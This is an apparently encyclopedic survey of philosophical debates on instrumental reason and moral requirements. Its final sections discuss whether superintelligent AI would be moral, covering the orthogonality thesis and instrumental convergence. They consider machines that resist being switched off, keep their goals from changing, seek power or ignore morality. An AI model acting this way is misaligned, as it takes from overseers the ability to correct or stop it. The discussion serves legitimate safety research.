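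### Kong and the Mafioso

Kong objects that Korsgaard's view is not Kant's. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that the instrumental principle is analytic, meaning that we can find it by analyzing the idea of willing an end. He denies that the moral law is analytic and thinks it is much harder to justify. Korsgaard instead analyzes the idea of being a rational agent. Kong argues that this stretches Kant's notion of an analytic truth so far that one could derive the moral law in the same way, which would remove Kant's contrast between the moral law and the instrumental principle. For Kant, she says, the instrumental principle applies to someone just because he has an end, good or bad, and he can escape it by giving up the end.

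Kong also thinks that Korsgaard's view is bad for morality. She borrows G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who adopts the end of killing someone. If the instrumental principle stands alone, he seems in some way committed to taking the means, and Kong suspects that Korsgaard wants to avoid this result. If willing an end always involves willing one's maxim as a universal law, then reason requires the Mafioso to give up his end, and he gets no support from instrumental reason. But according to Kong, moral reason can criticize efficient planning only if the two are distinct. She thinks the Mafioso can be an excellent planner and still be wrong to plan murders.

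Her own view is that instrumental reason gets its standards from theoretical knowledge and practical efficiency. Someone planning a course of action needs to understand causes and effects, and to notice what he can do in his circumstances. Korsgaard could reply to part of this that Kant may have been wrong in the *Groundwork*, and she thinks he later came closer to her own view. We don't need to choose between them to deal with the Mafioso. On the wide form of the instrumental principle, he can comply by dropping his plan, so it never follows that he ought to kill anyone.

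The idea that instrumental reason is mostly a matter of understanding causes fits Amelia well, because she would have stopped pursuing harmony if she had understood her mother better. It doesn't fit Ana, who already knows that she will miss the ferry unless she gets up.

### Instrumental reason without required ends

*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends Kant's *Groundwork* account against Korsgaard, arguing that there could be genuine instrumental norms even if there were no moral ones. In its main example, someone determined to lose twenty pounds concludes that he can do so only by giving up chocolate. He can't consistently be determined to lose the weight and unwilling to use the only means. Because he has a strong urge to eat chocolate, he experiences this requirement as a demand that he *ought* to give it up. The demand disappears if he abandons the diet. His own will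 created it, without needing a prior general command to take the means to one's ends.

The paper also treats happiness as an end that everyone has without having decided to pursue it. People can criticize their particular ends by asking whether these contribute to their happiness, so the dieter may have good reason not to abandon his diet at the first sight of a cake. This lets an instrumentalist say more about ends than Korsgaard allows. But a Humean can accept this too, because it assumes that people want happiness, not that reason requires them to want it.

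Korsgaard argued that the chain of reasons has to begin with a reason to pursue an end. The paper's reply is that a person can have a "subjective" reason for pursuing an end, which may consist only in her wanting it more than something else, even if she knows that it is bad for her or wrong. An "objective" reason refers to some standard or norm. If a decision based on a subjective reason can create an instrumental demand, then the demand doesn't depend on any principle about which ends to have.

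A subjective reason of this kind may not answer Korsgaard's question. It explains why the dieter chose to lose weight, but she was asking what gives him a reason to stick to his choice. The paper's real answer is that he can't consistently will the end and not the means. Korsgaard can then ask why he ought to be consistent. If the answer is that everyone ought to be, whatever they want, then the authority of this requirement doesn't come from any desire. In that case the paper has defended the independence of instrumental reason from morality, but not from categorical requirements.

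### Whether Hubin still accepts the first step

Korsgaard's and Hubin's views of the instrumental principle are compatible, though they seem opposed. Korsgaard holds that if reason really requires people to take the means to their ends, then something must give those ends normative status. Hubin holds that ultimate ends have no such status, and that people ought to take the means only in the sense that doing so is advisable from the standpoint of their ends. Korsgaard's charge of incoherence therefore applies only to instrumentalists who claim a kind of authority for the principle that Hubin does not.

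So Hubin escapes the charge of incoherence by giving up most of step 1, which says that every agent ought to take the means to her ends or give up those ends. He keeps the requirement to take the means, but only in the weaker sense that doing so is advisable. He loses the option of giving up the end, because what is advisable for Ana depends on what she values. If she values being at home tomorrow much more than another hour of conversation, it is advisable for her to leave and a mistake to give up the ferry, whereas the instrumental principle allows her to do either. Hubin can still accuse Ana of his "special kind of practical error", but that only classifies what she did. It doesn't add that she ought to have avoided it in any sense stronger than advisability. Finlay denies that there is an instrumental requirement, and Hubin ends up closer to him than his talk of what people "ought" to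 do suggests.

Wallace instead replies that the instrumental principle does bind Ana but needs no support from principles about ends. If he is right, Korsgaard's conclusion is false, and a Humean can accept the principle without accepting any required ends. But the principle then has the same authority as the requirement to have coherent beliefs, and that authority doesn't seem to come from Ana's desires either. The Humean would have blocked the inference from one categorical requirement to others, but would have admitted that there is one.

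Many Humeans would like to combine the two replies, but they can't do so consistently. If they tell Korsgaard that the principle needs no foundation because it only describes what serves a person's ends, they can tell Ana that she is about to miss the ferry and that missing it is bad given what she cares about. They can't also tell her that she is irrational, or that reason requires her either to get up or to stop intending to catch the ferry.

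## Attempts to derive moral requirements from the instrumental principle

A rationalist who thinks that Ana goes against reason when she walks past the injured man needs an argument for a moral requirement, and the best argument would use only what Humeans already accept. Several philosophers have tried to build such an argument from people's ends and the means to them. Their conclusions go beyond the instrumental principle, so each argument must add something to it.

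### Prudence

Prudence, or concern for one's own good over a whole life, seems the easiest requirement to derive from the instrumental principle. Many economists and philosophers think that a rational person maximizes the satisfaction of her own desires, and that she does this simply by taking the means to her ends. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, calls this combination of views instrumental egoism and argues that it is inconsistent. The instrumental principle requires people to take the means to whatever ends they have, but it doesn't require them to make maximum satisfaction an end, or to prefer it to some particular thing they want when the two conflict.

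Suppose Ana has a bad tooth and intends to avoid the dentist's drill. She knows that she will be in much worse pain in March if nobody treats the tooth. The instrumental principle requires her either to stay away from the dentist or to give up the end of avoiding the drill, but it doesn't settle which. To say that she should give up that end because of what she will want in March, we need a further principle about how much her future desires count.

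An egoist may reply that happiness isn't a further end, because it consists of as many as possible of the ends Ana already has. Korsgaard compares this with John Stuart Mill's argument that because each person's happiness is a good to that person, the sum of everyone's happiness is good. But a maximum need not include every part. Increasing total happiness may mean sacrificing one man's happiness, and he can reasonably ask why he should care about the total. Similarly, the plan that satisfies the most of Ana's desires may frustrate the one she feels most strongly tonight. So she can reasonably ask why she should be prudent, just as she can ask why she should be moral.

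The egoist may say instead that Ana doesn't really want to avoid the dentist. When someone is about to drink white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, we can truthfully tell her that she doesn't want to drink that. But Korsgaard denies that a heroin addict is in the same position, since he plainly wants the heroin. She quotes Bishop Butler's remark that people "daily, hourly sacrifice the greatest known interest to fancy". If people really wanted only what made them happy, nobody could knowingly act against prudence. The addict would merely have made a mistake, like the woman with the vinegar, and prudence would describe how people behave without requiring anything of them.

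Korsgaard concludes that an egoist has to be a kind of rationalist. He must hold that a person's good is the largest set of her desires that she can satisfy together, and that a desire outside this set has no claim on her. Nothing about means and ends supports this. He also needs an account of what gets Ana to the dentist. If her desire to avoid the toothache were strong enough, she wouldn't have been tempted to stay away. What moves her must be the thought that going is better for her overall, and in that case a thought about what reason favours can move people without help from a stronger desire. Humeans usually deny exactly this when the thought is a moral one. (An egoist could say that the thought of March revives her fear of the toothache until it is stronger than her fear of the drill. This often happens, but it isn't true of everyone who ought to see a dentist.)

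Humeans don't have to be egoists, though. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, contrasts Thomas Nagel's view that reasons are timeless with a theory on which they come from desires, which differ between people and change within one person's life. On that theory, Ana's pain in March gives her a reason now to get treatment only if treatment would serve some desire she has now. Most people care about their own futures, so on this theory they usually have reason to be prudent.

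The instrumental principle has strange implications for a man imagined by Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) considers a version of the story in which his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having booked a painful operation for that day. His earlier and later selves are then in conflict. But each day he takes the means to the ends he has that day, even when this means looking desperately for a way out of the hospital on Tuesday, so he never violates the instrumental principle. If he is irrational, it is because he ignores on Monday what he will care about on Tuesday.

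We might add a requirement of prudence to the instrumental principle. Sidgwick thought that if we may ask why anyone should give up a present pleasure for the greater happiness of someone else, we may also ask why she should give it up for a greater pleasure in her own future. Nagel turned this comparison into an argument for altruism. He thought that an altruistic person treats herself as one person among others, just as a prudent person treats the present as one time among others.

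But someone can accept the requirement about times and reject the one about persons. Korsgaard separates two ideas combined in the word "prudence". One is a requirement of balancing: when we pursue one project, we must take account of its effects on our others. This is why we look for efficient means, since wasting time on one project leaves less for the rest. The other idea is that the good we are pursuing is our own. Balancing is not in itself selfish, because a person's projects may include a friend's welfare or a political cause. But she balances only the projects she has. If none of Ana's projects, now or later, gives her any interest in the injured man, she can balance them perfectly and still walk past him.

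### Gewirth's argument from agency

Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, thought that every agent has to accept a moral principle simply because she acts for ends. His argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) is long, but the main steps are these, as Ana might go through them:

1. I act for ends that seem to me worth pursuing.
2. Whatever my ends are, I need freedom and well-being to pursue them.
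3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought not to interfere with them.
5. My ground for claiming this right is only that I am an agent with ends.
6. Every other agent has the same ground.
7. So I must accept that every agent has this right, and that I ought to respect it.

Gewirth used "freedom" to mean control over one's own behaviour, and "well-being" to mean chiefly life, health and the other conditions of acting successfully. The argument doesn't assume that Ana cares about anyone. A Humean can accept steps 1 to 3 without much difficulty, because step 3 only applies the instrumental principle to something Ana needs for all her ends. Steps 6 and 7 add the fairly modest requirement that she treat like cases alike.

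The problem is step 4. If Ben locks Ana in a cellar, he takes away something she needs for everything she wants to do. She will resist him and regard what he is doing as a disaster, but she doesn't have to think that he has any reason to let her out. Her need for freedom gives her a reason to protect it, but whether Ben ought to respect it depends on his reasons, which her ends don't determine. Bernard Williams, among others, objected to the argument along these lines.

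Let O(x, y) stand for "x ought to protect y's freedom", and let a be Ana. The instrumental principle supports O(a, a). If Ana has to treat like cases alike, she must accept the general form of this:

for every x, O(x, x)

In words, everyone ought to protect her own freedom. But Gewirth needs

for every x and every y, O(x, y)

which says that everyone ought to protect everyone's freedom, and this doesn't follow. Imagine that Ana and a stranger both run for the last seat on the ferry. She can agree that he has as good a reason to take the seat as she has, and it would be inconsistent of her to deny it. But it isn't inconsistent of her to try to sit down first.

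Gewirth replied that if Ana denies that others ought to leave her free, she must hold that they may interfere with her, and so accept that she may lose something she has just said she must have. But "may" and "must" can depend on different people's ends. Ana can think, without contradicting herself, that nothing in Ben's ends counts against locking her up and that her own ends require her to stop him.

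Gewirth's defenders also argue that if being an agent is enough to commit Ana to valuing what agents need, she must value it for every agent. But being an agent commits her only to valuing what *she* needs, because the commitment rests on her needing it to achieve her ends. The stranger's freedom isn't a means to her ends, or at least not to all of them. To show that she must value it anyway, Gewirth has to add that one person's need gives other people a reason.

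### Means that every end requires

Some Kantians use the first half of Gewirth's argument for the more limited purpose of answering Sharon Street. Street is a constructivist: she thinks truths about reasons depend entirely on what follows from the standpoint of creatures who value things. Kantian constructivists such as Korsgaard agree, and add that some values follow from the standpoint of any agent. Street, a Humean constructivist, denies this. She thinks a person's reasons depend on the particular values that person happens to have.

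Street argues that a claim such as "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity" can mean one of two things. It may mean that there is a reason that holds independently of anyone's values, but constructivists don't believe in such reasons. Or it may be true because of what the word "agent" means, as "to be a parent, you must have a child" is true because of what "parent" means. The sentence about parents gives nobody a reason to have children. Likewise, a creature that valued nothing wouldn't be an agent making a mistake, because it wouldn't be an agent.

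Kantians reply that the "must" can also be instrumental. Some things are means to any end. Nobody can play chess, raise a family or study philosophy without being alive, and even a person planning suicide has to be alive to carry out the plan. So every agent has an instrumental reason to stay alive, at least for now, and she can't escape it by changing her ends. Kantians who argue this way call such reasons categorical instrumental reasons. They come from the agent's own ends, so constructivists can accept them, but they don't depend on which ends she has.

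The reply then applies the dilemma to Street. She accepts the instrumental principle and uses it to explain how people can make mistakes by their own standards. If she gives it up, she loses that explanation, and her theory risks collapsing into scepticism about all reasons. If she keeps it, she has to admit that some reasons follow from agency as such. Her main argument for Humean constructivism is that attempts to derive values from agency fail, so she would then have no good argument against becoming a Kantian.

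The reply also addresses a sceptic who rejects the instrumental principle at this point. James Skidmore imagines a man who says he intends to spend the weekend at the beach. The last bus leaves in an hour and he knows of no other way to get there, but he won't take it because he hates buses. Yet he keeps talking happily about lying on the sand. Skidmore thinks we can't make sense of him as having that end. Finlay could agree, since on his view such a man doesn't intend to go, so the example doesn't show that reason requires anything of him.

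The instrumental reply to Street is right that the principle, together with a fact about what agents need, requires something fairly definite of everyone. The wide form of the principle tends to hide this. In every earlier example, people could comply by giving up the end. But when a means is necessary to all ends, they can comply in this way only by having no ends at all.

It requires very little, though. A person planning suicide needs to stay alive only until the plan succeeds, and a mother who runs into a burning house to save her child would serve her end badly by putting her own survival first. Freedom may be more useful, but how much of it an agent needs depends on her ends. A monk who has vowed obedience needs much less than an explorer. Defenders of the reply hope to find further necessary means, perhaps including a legal order that protects people from one another's arbitrary power,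 but each one they add is harder to accept as necessary for every possible end.

The dilemma also threatens Street's view less than it seems to. She may have to withdraw the claim that nothing definite follows from being an agent, but she can say, as Finlay does about every instrumental "ought", that each agent's reason to stay alive comes from that agent's own ends. Unlike the argument in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, this one doesn't assume that anybody's ends are good or that reason requires any particular ends. It therefore gives Street no reason to accept moral requirements, her main disagreement with the Kantians. Korsgaard acknowledges this gap in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), where she says that her argument shows at most that you must value your own humanity, and that she needs another argument for obligations to other people.

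### Caligula

Street tests such arguments with a character invented by Allan Gibbard, the ideally coherent Caligula. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs about the world, his values don't conflict, and he reasons without error about how to get what he wants. Street accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture people.

The real Roman emperor may not have been like Gibbard's Caligula. A human being who enjoys cruelty usually wants other things too, such as affection or the good opinion of people he respects, and his cruelty may be a mistake by the standard of those values. Gibbard's Caligula has no such values. Street thinks that if we imagine him in detail, we will find him so unlike anyone we have met that we should be less confident about his reasons. She can also say that the rest of us have excellent reasons to imprison him.

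Categorical instrumental reasons apply to Caligula as to anybody else. He needs to be alive and free in order to torture people, so he has reason to hire guards and avoid poisoned mushrooms. He also knows that his victims need their freedom and health as much as he needs his, and he uses this knowledge to hurt them more effectively. He accepts that they have every reason to escape, and that another Caligula would have reason to torture him. If Gewirth's step 4 were a matter of logic, Caligula would be contradicting himself somewhere, but the contradiction is very hard to find.

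A Kantian may look for the source of moral requirements in the idea of a free will instead of the idea of means. *How We Can Be Free* sets out Kant's argument that a rational agent can't regard anything outside her own will as determining what she does. Her will must still act on some law, but not one that something else gives her. According to Kant, the only law left is one that binds because of its universal form, so she must act only on principles that could be laws for everyone. The paper counts both this principle and the general principle of taking means to ends as parts of the "logic of practical reason".

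This would explain why someone who accepts one of the principles should accept the other, but it doesn't derive the moral one from the instrumental one. The added step is the claim that a will with no law from outside must follow a law that everyone could follow. Caligula might say that his will follows its own law, which is to take the means to his chosen ends, and that he doesn't object to other people following theirs. A Kantian will answer that Caligula treats his cruelty as a reason only because he happens to enjoy it, so a desire is governing him. If that is a defect, it also affects nearly everything that people do for pleasure, including catching ferries to sleep in their own beds. Kantians can say that Ana's maxim about the ferry could be a law for everyone and Caligula's could not, but he is questioning whether a maxim must pass that test.

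### Smith's ideal agent

In papers from the 2010s, the philosopher Michael Smith argues that Caligula could not be an ideal agent. He starts from the idea that "agent", like "toaster", names a kind of thing with a function, and that we can work out what a good agent would be like.

1. An agent has the capacity to find out what the world is like and to satisfy her desires in it.
2. An ideal agent has this capacity to the full, and exercises it reliably.
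3. Some desires would lead her to interfere with it. A mother who badly wants to believe that her son is safe might ignore the evidence that he isn't. So an ideal agent must have a stronger desire not to interfere with her own reasoning.
4. Reasoning and acting take time, and she depends on her later self to continue them. So she must also want to help her later self to have and exercise these capacities, and not to interfere.
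5. It would be arbitrary to care about the capacities of her later self and not about those of other agents.
6. What a person has reason to do is what the ideal version of herself would want her to do. So everyone has reason to help others to have and exercise their rational capacities, and not to interfere with them.

Smith begins with something close to instrumental rationality, since his ideal agent is extremely good at getting what she wants. He derives from steps 3 and 4 that she must have certain desires, whatever else she wants, and step 6 turns these desires into reasons for ordinary people. This is more than Gewirth derives from the idea of a necessary means. Even if Ana does not care whether the injured man can think and act, on Smith's account she has a reason to help him, because her ideal self would care.

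The main objection is to step 5. An ideal agent has the desires in steps 3 and 4 because her own capacities would be unreliable without them. A desire not to interfere with a stranger's reasoning protects the stranger's capacities, not hers. So stopping at her later self isn't arbitrary, because the rest of the argument gives a reason to. She does rely on other people, for instance when she believes what they tell her, but then she needs *them* to be truthful and leave her alone. Interfering with them would threaten her own capacities only if they retaliated or stopped talking to her, and a Caligula with enough guards need not worry about that.

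Smith's best reply is to press the comparison between other times and other people that Sidgwick and Nagel used. Step 4 seems plausible partly because we find it natural to care about our own futures, and that concern is not just a wish for someone to finish our current projects. If an ideal agent must care about her later self for its own sake, the reason she must may also require her to care about other people. A Humean can answer that an ideal agent needs her later self to finish what she has begun, and that reason doesn't require any further concern for it. The Humean then has to accept that an ideal agent could be indifferent to pain she will feel next Tuesday. Many people find this hard to believe, but a Humean who has already accepted Caligula will probably accept it too.

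### Schroeder's reasons for everyone

Humeans may be able to explain why everyone has reasons to be moral without accepting any of these additions. In *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, Schroeder (2007) describes two men invited to a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley can't stand it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. Foot and Mackie concluded that if all reasons depend on desires in this way, no reason could apply to people regardless of what they want. Schroeder thinks this doesn't follow.

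Schroeder's first point is that Ronnie's desire explains why the dancing is a reason for him, but isn't part of the reason. Similarly, the conditions that make someone president of the United States aren't parts of the president. So one fact can be a reason for a person because of several different desires. Susan wants coffee, and she also wants to discuss an idea with other philosophers, who gather where there is coffee. The fact that there is coffee in the lounge is a reason for her to go there, and it would still be a reason if she lost one of these desires. A fact that would be a reason given *any* desire a person might have would be a reason for everyone, and nobody could escape it by changing what she wanted. Each person's reason would still depend on her having some desire.

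Few actions are necessary no matter what a person wants, so Schroeder also needs a generous account of what it takes for an action to promote a desire. He imagines a driver who wants to be home by six. Of two equally pretty routes, one gives her an even chance of arriving in time and the other is certain to make her late. Her desire gives her some reason to take the first, and it would still do so if the chance fell to one in a hundred. If such a small chance is enough, it is less far-fetched that acting morally promotes almost any desire at least slightly.

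The obvious objection is that such a reason would be weak. The driver's reason to take the second route shrinks towards nothing as her chance of being on time does, whereas the reason not to murder people is strong, and equally strong for everybody. Schroeder replies that this objection depends on Proportionalism, his name for the assumption that the weight of a reason varies with the strength of the desire behind it and with how well the action promotes that desire. He rejects this assumption because, in his view, a desire explains why someone has a reason, but something else explains the reason's weight.

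His account also needs this separation because, if a slight connection with any desire is enough for a reason, people have reasons to do many silly or dreadful things. His cousin Lucille, who wants above all to be a successful axe-murderer, has a reason to practise her swing. He accepts this but says that the reason is a very poor one, and that we hear "there is a reason for her to do it" as false because people don't usually mention reasons that aren't worth considering. He compares this to the claim that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds absurd until he explains that the car contains plenty of iron and that this is about as bad as reasons get.

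If this works, Humeans can say that everyone has a weighty reason not to murder, without adding a requirement of reason. Moral reasons would then be categorical in application, in Foot's terms, and even someone indifferent to morality would have them. But their force would still come from desires, because a creature that wanted nothing would have no reasons. So a Humean who follows Schroeder can accept what most people want from categorical authority while denying that any reason is wholly independent of desire.

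Schroeder acknowledges that two parts of his account are unfinished. He hasn't shown in that paper that moral actions do promote every desire, which he says would take considerable explanation. He also needs to show that the reasons have the right weights. On his view, a weightier reason is one that ought to count for more when people deliberate. A rationalist will ask where this "ought" comes from. If it comes from each person's desires, Lucille may give a great deal of weight to her reason to practise when she deliberates. If it binds her whatever she wants, it looks like another categorical requirement, one about weighing reasons. Schroeder would presumably explain the "ought" by further reasons that everyone shares, but then he has to show that everyone does share them and that they are weighty too.

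### What would tell Ana to stop

Prudence requires Ana to stop for the injured man only if walking past him would be bad for her. She may lie awake for weeks afterwards, or one day need help from someone who remembers that she gave none. If she will sleep soundly and nobody will ever know, prudence gives her no reason to stop, and whether she should depends on her other reasons.

On Gewirth's argument, Ana must accept that the man needs his life and health as she needs hers, but she can accept this without stopping to help. Gewirth has to add that the man's need gives him a claim on her, and explain why it is a claim to help. Ana didn't injure the man, and she doesn't interfere with him in the ordinary sense by walking past. Gewirth thought that the right to well-being does cover rescue when the rescuer gives up nothing comparable. A missed ferry is a small thing next to a man's life, so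 he would say that Ana should stop. If Ana had only categorical instrumental reasons, she would just have to look after herself on a dark road.

Smith's argument accounts better for the difference between harming and helping, because his ideal agent wants to help others as well as to leave them alone. A man who is losing consciousness is losing his capacity to reason and act, and the desire to help concerns that capacity. Smith needs only his step 5, but that step moves from Ana's concern for herself to a concern for strangers.

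Schroeder's account has the advantage that Ana doesn't have to want anything new. But she wants to catch the ferry, and stopping will make her miss it. To give her a reason to stop, Schroeder must show how helping the man promotes something she wants, perhaps seeing her garden in the morning, and the explanation must work equally well for travellers who want different things. He must then explain why this reason outweighs her much more obvious reason to keep walking.

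A rationalist could also say that the man's injury is a reason for Ana to stop, whatever she wants. Gewirth needs this claim or a very similar one at step 4, and Smith needs it at step 5, so a rationalist who starts with it gives up little except the hope of deriving it. He would then have to defend it directly against Humeans, by arguing about the case of the man in the road.

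## Whether intelligence could bring moral constraints with it

If reason requires Ana to stop for the injured man, we might expect someone who reasons better than she does to stop more readily. Philosophers have debated a version of this idea about artificial intelligence. People may one day build a machine that reasons far better than any human, and it would be reassuring to learn that its intelligence would bring moral constraints with it.

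### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can't count on intelligence to bring moral constraints with it. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A brilliant agent could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or only about there being as many paperclips as possible.

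Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. This definition makes his orthogonality thesis sound almost trivial, since being good at achieving goals implies nothing about which goals one has. But the thesis has exceptions, which is why he qualifies it with the words "more or less". A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a system that could alter itself and strongly wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. He adds in a note that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a machine any goal we liked.

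Bostrom finds some support for his orthogonality thesis in the Humean theory of motivation, on which beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If that is true, a machine could learn every moral truth without acquiring any motive to act on it. But he says the thesis doesn't depend on this theory. Even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even work so differently from us that nothing in it corresponded to a belief or a desire.

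The Humean theory of motivation is distinct from the Humean claim about reasons, and the orthogonality thesis implies nothing about reasons. For example, Parfit thinks that a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but says the man need not be unintelligent, since he could be superb at planning and prediction. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if there are objective moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be excellent at finding means to its ends but lack some other faculty that full understanding requires. A rationalist can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis if she thinks reason involves more than what Bostrom calls intelligence.

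### Finding means and accepting norms

It helps to separate four claims that someone might make about a system:

1. It is good at finding means to ends.
2. It is subject to the instrumental principle.
3. It recognises some requirement as binding on it.
4. That requirement moves it to act.

*Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026) reports a robust tendency for people to infer both moral competence and moral motivation from a machine's intelligence.

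A chess program shows how much these claims differ. It finds means to checkmate extremely well, but Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that it has no information about the rest of the world, or even about what the pieces look like. If a programming error makes it throw away a won game, we say it has a fault and somebody repairs it. We don't call it irrational, as we do Ana when she stays in her chair. Ana keeps her end while neglecting the means, and it isn't clear that the program has an end in the sense that she does. Perhaps it does, since it pursues checkmate whatever its opponent does, and on Finlay's account tracking a target is a large part of intending something. In that case the instrumental principle may apply to the program, but the program still doesn't recognise the principle, because it never considers what it ought to do.

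*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) draws a similar line between systems that norms govern and systems that we merely evaluate against norms. It argues that norms cannot govern any system built to optimise, and that such systems are sophisticated instruments, not agents. This conclusion is awkward for philosophers like Korsgaard and Smith, who try to derive the requirements of reason from what it is to be an agent. Such requirements bind only agents, so if a machine could design weapons and outwit governments without being an agent, they would not apply to it.

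*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that even an AI without sentience could have the capacity to form judgments and constrain its actions in the light of moral norms, and that the leading language models already show "considerable normative competence". Even if this is right, it shows that an intelligent machine can respond to moral norms, not that every intelligent machine must.

A machine might also do what a requirement demands without recognising the requirement. Sanwoolu (2025) argues in *Kantian deontology for AI* that AI systems cannot have practical judgment, but that transformer models (the design behind most language models) have a functional equivalent, which lets them form maxims that take account of morally relevant facts. Such a machine might act as Kant's test requires without being any more of a moral agent than the chess program.

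### What each length of the list implies

If Finlay is right that there are no categorical requirements, then an intelligent machine has none to discover. The paperclip machine ought to melt down the cars relative to its own end, and ought to leave them alone relative to the good of the people who need to get to hospital. It could work out both truths and be interested only in the one about paperclips.

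If the instrumental principle is the only categorical requirement of reason, as Dreier thought, intelligence may bring consistency. A very intelligent machine would probably comply with the principle nearly all the time, but it could comply equally well whether its goal was to nurse the sick or to kill them.

Consistency might even make such a machine more dangerous. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some means, such as staying in existence and keeping one's final goals from changing, are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines the related claim that agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power if they are instrumentally rational. This resembles the idea behind the Kantian reply to Street, that every agent has reason to secure whatever all ends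 require. The Kantians hoped to argue from this idea towards morality, whereas Bostrom concludes that we may find such machines hard to stop. Both could be right about what the machine needs, but it needs its own freedom, not ours, which was also the problem with Gewirth's argument.

Suppose that the list is longer and includes a moral requirement, perhaps because Korsgaard is right that the instrumental principle can't stand alone. If the paperclip machine is an agent, then it ought not to turn people into paperclips, whatever it wants. But it might do so anyway, just as Ana can walk past the injured man even if she ought to stop. The requirement would affect the machine's behaviour only if any sufficiently competent agent would recognise it, and recognising it would motivate that agent.

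Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, makes much the same point by listing three conditions. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and learning it must compel the agent to act accordingly. He calls these together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that they all hold, though he declines to give this a probability of zero. Realism isn't strictly necessary, since a Kantian who thinks the moral law comes from the rational will could still use the second and third conditions.

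### Whether recognition moves

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also says that agents with free will can break moral rules, unlike physical laws, and deserve blame when they do. Such an agent could see what morality requires and do something else. So the argument supports the conclusion that the AI *ought* to align with objective values, not that it will.

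To close this gap, a realist can appeal to motivational internalism. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines this as the view that there is a necessary link between sincerely judging an action wrong and having at least a minimal motivation not to do it. But a minimal motivation may not be enough, because someone who judges it wrong to walk past the man may feel some motivation to stop and still walk past him to catch her ferry.

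In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung imagines a person who gives others excellent moral advice and writes good papers on ethics but is completely unmoved by any of it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist but deny that this person makes genuine moral judgments, perhaps because the person uses words like "wrong" only to report what others call wrong. So internalism doesn't rule out a machine that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies that the machine's announcement wasn't a sincere moral judgment, which Dung observes "is not comforting".

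The argument that intelligence brings moral constraints with it needs a single sense of "recognise" on which intelligence leads agents to recognise moral requirements and recognising those requirements moves them. If recognising a requirement includes being moved by it, we have no assurance that skill at prediction and planning leads to recognition. If it means only being able to give the right answers about the requirement, a superintelligent machine would presumably recognise it but might not be moved by it.

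Perhaps few philosophers accept everything the argument needs. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. He adds that realists seem less likely than others to be internalists, so the share who hold both views is probably quite small.

A rationalist can answer by using the instrumental principle as a companion again. We wouldn't say that someone was good at practical reasoning if she always knew the means to her ends but never took them. So being moved to act is part of competence in the instrumental case, and perhaps in the moral case too. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't help to predict what a machine will do. A machine that never took the means to its goals would achieve nothing, and its designers would scrap it or start again. A machine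 that understood morality and ignored it could still achieve nearly all its goals, so its capability wouldn't ensure that its moral knowledge moved it.

Even if both premises were true, the result might not be good for us. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that the correct morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible. As Häggström explains, a machine that acted on this morality would rearrange all the matter it could reach into whatever form yields the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are very unlikely to be that form. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would leave us the Milky Way.

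### Whether the case for existential risk uses two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument that AI threatens human survival is invalid because its two premises are true only in different senses of "intelligence". The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept the first premise only for general intelligence, the all-round kind that humans have, because a machine would need much more of it than we have to escape our control. They accept the orthogonality thesis only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.

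Müller and Cannon doubt that both claims can use the same notion of intelligence. If it is general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks false, because people with general intelligence reflect on their goals and change them. An adult playing chess with a small child may see that the point isn't to crush her, and let her win. If it is instrumental intelligence, a chess program already has plenty and is harmless, because it can't think about anything except the board. It becomes dangerous only if it can also consider things like its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. But if it can do that, Müller and Cannon ask why it should stop there. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that is supposed to be able to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Drawing the line between these two thoughts seems arbitrary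 to them.

Dung's reply, which I think is the best one, is that the orthogonality thesis is about whether goals are independent of intelligence, not whether moral thinking is. The Go program can have any thought that Müller and Cannon list, and can consider whether to give up trying to win. But if winning is its only final goal, it has no motive to give that goal up, since doing so would normally lead to fewer wins. Müller and Cannon foresee a reply of this sort and ask whether a superintelligent AI without motivation is possible, and whether it would be dangerous, but this machine is intensely motivated to win at Go.

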